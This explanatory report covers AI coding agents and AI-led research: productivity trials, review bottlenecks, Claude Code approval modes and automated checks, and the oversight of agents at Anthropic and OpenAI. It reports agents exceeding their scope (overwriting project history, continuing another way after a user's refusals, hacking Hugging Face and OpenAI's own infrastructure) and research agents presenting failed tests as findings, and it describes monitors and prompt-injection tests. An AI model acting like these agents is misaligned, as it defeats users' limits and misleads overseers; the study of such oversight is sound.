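In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that the results were unreliable.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
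| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, but METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, found posts that announced an 18% productivity boost. The 18% estimate comes from only ten people, and its interval includes no effect. If it were right, an 18% cut in time would allow 22% more work per hour.

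The trial's main problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

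Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 1.9 hours each and the other four take half an hour each. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 20 hours to 13.4, or by 33%. But if she leaves the four that AI does quickly out of the trial, it measures a cut of only 5%. Randomization cannot correct this, because she removes those tasks before the rest are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

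The bias is smaller if most people submit all their tasks. If five developers have the same ten tasks and two of them each hold back four, the remaining 42 tasks would take 84 hours without AI and 63 with it, a cut of 25%. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but the missing developers probably included those who use AI most. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved.

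An outside reanalysis gives this concern some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The cut was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD did not calculate how uncertain these estimates are, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can measure AI's effect on the tasks that developers withheld.

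Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took, and several developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time for this reason. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and review, and works on something else during the 40 minutes that the agent runs. She could report the full hour, which would mean AI made the task 20% slower, or only her own 20 minutes, which would mean it cut her time by 60%.

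METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The change among the returning developers is consistent with this, but the trial cannot show how large the gain was.

One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not show how either group would compare with people working without AI.

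### Why people report larger gains than trials measure

People still reported large gains in 2026. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

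Part of the gap between speed and value arises because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. Her old day's work now takes six hours, so she is 33% more productive at it. If she still spends half her day on each type of task, she produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by that measure she is 50% more productive. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

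Her answer to "how long would this have taken you without AI?" is therefore honest but overstates the value of using AI. The overstatement can be very large when AI makes a task so quick that people do it even though they barely need it, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set.

This cannot explain the error in the 2025 trial, because the developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. They may have mistaken less effort for less time. In that case, people could keep delegating work they would finish faster themselves, because they find delegating less tiring.

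### More pull requests, especially in newer code

Company records don't depend on what developers remember, but companies rarely assign AI tools at random. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

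The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with continued use. That later gain is less certain, because productive developers may have used AI more. Other statistical methods also gave smaller estimates, one of which was consistent with no effect.

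The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This may help explain why the company's results differ from those of METR's first trial, in which the developers worked on large, mature projects. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories.

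### Why releases rise less than code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens between writing code and publishing software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows estimated output with code completion and with both kinds of agent, relative to no AI.

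| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits thus led to only 30% more releases. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure of useful work, because AI can use more code to do the same thing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that developers in the 2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

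Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the later steps, especially review. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 24. If agents double the number written to 40, the team can merge only 24, 20% more than before, and the review queue grows by 16 every week.

Demirer and colleagues measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simple version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is:

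Y = (½C^−3 + ½L^−3)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and L is the human effort that turns it into finished software, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If C doubles and L stays the same, output rises by 21%. Output cannot rise by more than 26%, however much code the AI writes, unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

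A team with too much to review can let changes wait, move more people to reviewing, use AI reviewers or check less carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found longer waits in data from 718 firms. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), firms produced 30% more lines of code after adopting agents, but their rate of completing whole features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from about 7 days to 10.5. Reviewers sent back almost twice the share of pull requests for changes, so the delay came from the quality of the code as well as the amount. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, while AI took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests.

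The company that He and colleagues studied relied much more on AI reviewers. Its pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. Such an approval could mean either that a reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong or that nobody read it closely.

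The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that appear months later and code that becomes harder to maintain. People at the company reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total, and the company's records do not show how many errors reviewers would have caught in the rest.

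## Approval prompts in Claude Code

An approval prompt lets the user stop a single action before the agent takes it, whereas code review catches mistakes after the agent has finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changes files and runs programs on the developer's own computer, so a wrong action can delete work or publish something private. Under its original settings, it asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls those settings "purposefully conservative" but says that users could not start a large task and walk away.

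### What users switch off

Users can change how often the agent asks for approval by choosing a mode, even during a session. The table lists the main modes, based on Anthropic's *permission modes* and related documentation.

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before changing files or running commands |
| Accept edits | It changes files without asking, but still asks about other actions |
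| Don't ask | It gives up any action that the user has not already allowed |
| Auto | An automated check decides on the riskier actions |
| Bypass permissions | It does almost everything without asking |

Users can also write rules for particular actions. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, while a deny rule blocks it even in bypass mode.

Many people had used these options to stop the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

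*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

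### Longer turns and more automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so the increase came from a very small share of turns.

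People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who switch off the prompts can no longer refuse a bad action and have to interrupt instead. Some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals, so experienced users may not intervene more overall. They may also give the agent harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so some of them may have trusted it more from the start.

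The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or to supply technical context it lacked (32%). Much of the interaction was therefore about how to do the work, which a yes-or-no prompt about one command does not address.

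### Do people hold capable agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model release. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time.

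The comparison with METR's estimate is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's figure is in human working time. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a 4-hour-49-minute task in about 41 minutes. Turns of 42 minutes are therefore compatible with users delegating the longest tasks the agent can handle.

The steady increase suggests that something other than new models mattered. Growing trust could explain it, but so could more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI, says the longest turns rebounded when Opus 4.6 was released, which would mean that model releases matter more than Anthropic suggests.

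Many people may have small requests, so the short median turn does not show reluctance to delegate either. To establish an overhang, researchers would have to give similar tasks to agents with more and less autonomy and compare the results, including the harm caused by mistakes. Usage records contain only the tasks that people chose to hand over. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the sessions, so Claude judged how complex the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

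Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions that its models took in other companies' software. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, since Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were for software development, where people can test the work before release. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

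### Users reject plans more often than actions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. If 97% of the actions were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive user would have approved the same share, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

The difference between the two figures is more informative. A plan shows what the agent intends to do and why, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A command may be a single line that she has to work out, and it arrives in the middle of other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed approval designs and found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. But most commercial products request approval for individual commands and show very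 little. Plans also leave more room for taste, so a user may reject one that contains no error because she prefers another approach.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check.

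| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. If a refusal by either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The experiment doesn't show how often either would have refused a safe command, because every command it scored was dangerous.

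Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user would answer about 5,900 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped at the early rate, and about 20,000 at the later rate. The decline fits Bainbridge's point about vigilance. But some of it may reflect differences between the testers who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late, unless the vendor randomized when it appeared.

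The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. Developers protecting their own projects would probably refuse more. But to match the automated check, they would have to refuse dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did, so the setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A larger concern is that Anthropic was testing its own product, on commands that were clearly dangerous. Commands that are dangerous only in a particular project would be harder for the check to catch, and might give a developer who knows the project more of an advantage.

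An earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, came closer to such cases. It used 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the automated check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

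Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

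### Automated checking becomes the default

Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users or their administrators had chosen another setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The published figures cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for errands such as the email to the professor, where no program can test the result.

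In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without a check, because developers can review and reverse the edits. For riskier actions, a separate model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, then decides whether the user has authorised it. This model does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

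Auto mode is thus a form of routing, and its advantage depends on what it replaces. Anthropic describes it as a substantial improvement for users who had skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. In August the company still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves before important changes to live systems. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most productive developers adopted it first.

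In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have run. That rate matters more for an agent that works for hours. If each dangerous action had an independent 11% chance of running, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of ten would run.

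Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against those models without it.

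He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. This limit does not depend on a person or a model recognising each dangerous action. But it restricts what the agent can do, and someone has to decide in advance what the agent needs. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer. It says they are safe, but users have to reconfigure them for each new capability.

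### Planning, limits and review

Developers also supervise agents in ways other than answering prompts. For the independent study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers set limits, planned with the agent and reviewed its results, but rarely watched it in real time. They mostly delegated small tasks, which left less to watch. When an agent went wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with a better request than to redirect it.

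The developers put effort into planning partly to save effort later. They broke work into pieces they could test separately, and some wrote the central lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. Park and colleagues found similar habits in 102 discussion threads on Reddit. Some developers had the agent interview them about missing details, or asked a second model to criticise the plan. Others listed the files the agent could change and what it must leave alone. They said a good plan let them leave the agent running while they did something else.

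Developers also limit what the agent may access, but they seem to pay less attention once it starts asking for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 48% said they read approval prompts carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and the experiment with testers suggests that the share who read prompts carefully may be lower than 48%.

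Writing rules in advance helps only if the rules specify whether an action is allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared standing rules with approval of each action and with automated review in an experiment where 113 participants went through a simulated day of work. It found that the standing rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved most of the overreaching actions.

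Even after refusing a request, users may not know what they have prevented. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may have clicked out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. A system that learned from such clicks would ask less often about actions that users had approved without considering them.

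In Salerno's survey, the most common approach was to step in during the work. 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent, and 52% said they checked the result once it had finished. Asked a separate question, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes themselves. The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other form of oversight. One approved every line of code because his coworkers would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Others skimmed the code, treated passing tests as proof that it was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One developer, who had learned the programming language Go only within the past month, shipped a feature in it after reading lines that "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code, but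 the interviews didn't measure how many errors they let through.

Developers who review only the code may also miss what the agent did along the way, such as opening a private file or changing a setting outside the project. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, and recommends that teams review logs of these actions alongside the code. It also recommends that managers set aside time for supervision, because most of the developers found it demanding even when agents had reduced their workload.

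## Handing AI research to AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that develop AI agents also use them to build their next generation of models. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Checking a billion decisions at one per second would take about 1,650 people working full time for the month, so asking a person to approve each one is impractical. Instead, an automated monitor checks every action, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

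### How Anthropic measures Claude's share

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

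Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training method makes a model worse at reading long documents. At AL3 she might choose the comparison and the documents, have Claude write the code, and decide after each run what to try next. At AL4 she would ask Claude to find out whether she is right, and Claude would design and run most of the study under her supervision. At AL5 Claude would notice the problem itself, decide what work was needed, test a solution and put it into use.

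Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, so about two-thirds of the work was collaborative, with people still giving close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

To produce these figures, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models overrated Claude's role equally in both months, the 26% would be too high, but that bias could hardly explain the whole rise. Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 is probably a harder problem, because written records may omit a conversation in which a researcher told Claude's user what to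 try next.

The share of work led by Claude can also rise without people handing over any of their existing work. If staff did their old work as before and added 35 tasks led by Claude for every 100 old ones, Claude would lead 26% of the total. Some of the new work may be worth little and get done only because AI makes it quick.

A person can supervise a task at AL4 without reading everything the agent did. A second monitor checks records of the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000. Further automated review reduces these to about 50 that go to people, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. The researcher who set a task may examine its result carefully, but Anthropic depends almost entirely on other AI systems to detect anything that went wrong along the way.

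### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set September 2026 as the deadline, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

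By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each person's workday was matched by about 25 hours of agent time, slightly more than one agent running day and night. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It includes the time agents spend on approaches that fail.

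Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The count does not distinguish a one-line reminder from an intervention that kept the task from failing. Still, a researcher who left an agent to work alone on such a task could not have expected the same success rate.

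The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for an accurate score, but uncertain outcomes are common in open-ended research, where people may disagree about what an experiment means even if it runs perfectly. The reported rates therefore probably apply best to work that someone can check.

OpenAI says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Licklider reserved much the same tasks for people in 1960. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that the agents produced, but that alone does not prove that people do the planning, because a one-page plan may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

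Agents also now give researchers some of the help they used to get from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

### Two research questions and two rejections

The companies' figures describe work that people steered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on entire projects without human help. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

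For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credit for experiments, a computer and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
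| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both scores were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and they proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small data sets they had hand-picked or invented, and when an idea failed a test, they reported the failure as a substantial finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and didn't fundamentally change course after that, although each finished with time left and more than half of its model credit unspent.

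As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to run a new experiment. In this case, AI could find many of the faults in a paper, but the agent that wrote it could not work out what to do about them. A person who read the same reviews on the second day might have told the agent to start again with real data. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that arrangement, which would have been closer to how OpenAI's researchers work.

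The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would avoid this, but it is also unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding tool, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between model and software is unlikely to explain them. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

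Two rejections show that a researcher cannot count on an agent to produce a publishable paper, but trying one could still save her time. Suppose a paper takes her 60 working days, and instructing the agent and judging its paper takes three. By the break-even rule for delegation, trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than once in 20 attempts. An agent that succeeded once in ten attempts, twice the break-even rate, would still fail twice in a row 81% of the time. The calculation leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that she recognises a bad paper, as these authors did after working on the same question for months.

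### Whether faster research speeds itself up

If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and may speed up the research again. In the extreme case, which the companies call recursive self-improvement, a system would design and develop its own successor with no human help. Kirgis and colleagues list Cunningham and colleagues (2026) among the forecasts of explosive progress in which AI does AI research.

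Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last, so progress keeps accelerating only if research speeds up by more than the work grows. Suppose a generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much work. The next generation then arrives after 12 × 1.3 / 1.5 = 10.4 months, and the one after that takes about 9 months if both factors stay the same. If each improvement instead takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the intervals lengthen to 14.4 and then 17.3 months, even though each generation still makes research faster.

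The best evidence on the pace comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's new report, published on 5 November, concludes that this speed-up has happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

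Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of that came from people using AI as an assistant, not from agents working alone. So at the company with the largest published figure for work that AI "leads", most of the speedup still seems to come from people and AI working together.

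In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

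S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.72. With s at 12, f must then be about 46%. Making that 46% instantaneous would raise S only to 1.84, so any large further gain would have to come from the other 54%, which might include reviewing code, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. These are parts of the work that Kirgis's agents mostly handled badly or that no agent can speed up.

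METR nevertheless saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The estimate of 1.9 could be too high, since the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

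In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will soon do well at the work it now does worst. A doubling of pace over one year could come from a self-reinforcing process or from a single jump by a few unusually good models. Telling these apart would take several more generations of models.

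Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

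### The pauses of summer 2026

Both companies gave their agents less freedom between July and September 2026, after agents acted outside their permitted scope. OpenAI's account is more detailed. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how OpenAI's agents had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which its models trained and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

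On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction did little to reduce training overall because researchers found other uses for the computers.

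By early September, some of the paused work had resumed under stronger controls, while other work remained on hold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days after OpenAI's announcement.

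Neither appeal proposes to stop delegating. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The first of these evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

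## Forecasts of how much work will be delegated

Anthropic and OpenAI hand more of their work to AI than most employers do, so their experience is a poor guide to the economy as a whole. Usage records and national surveys give a better idea of how much people delegate now. Forecasts are harder to interpret because most predict how much people will use AI rather than how much they will delegate to it.

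### How people divide work with Claude

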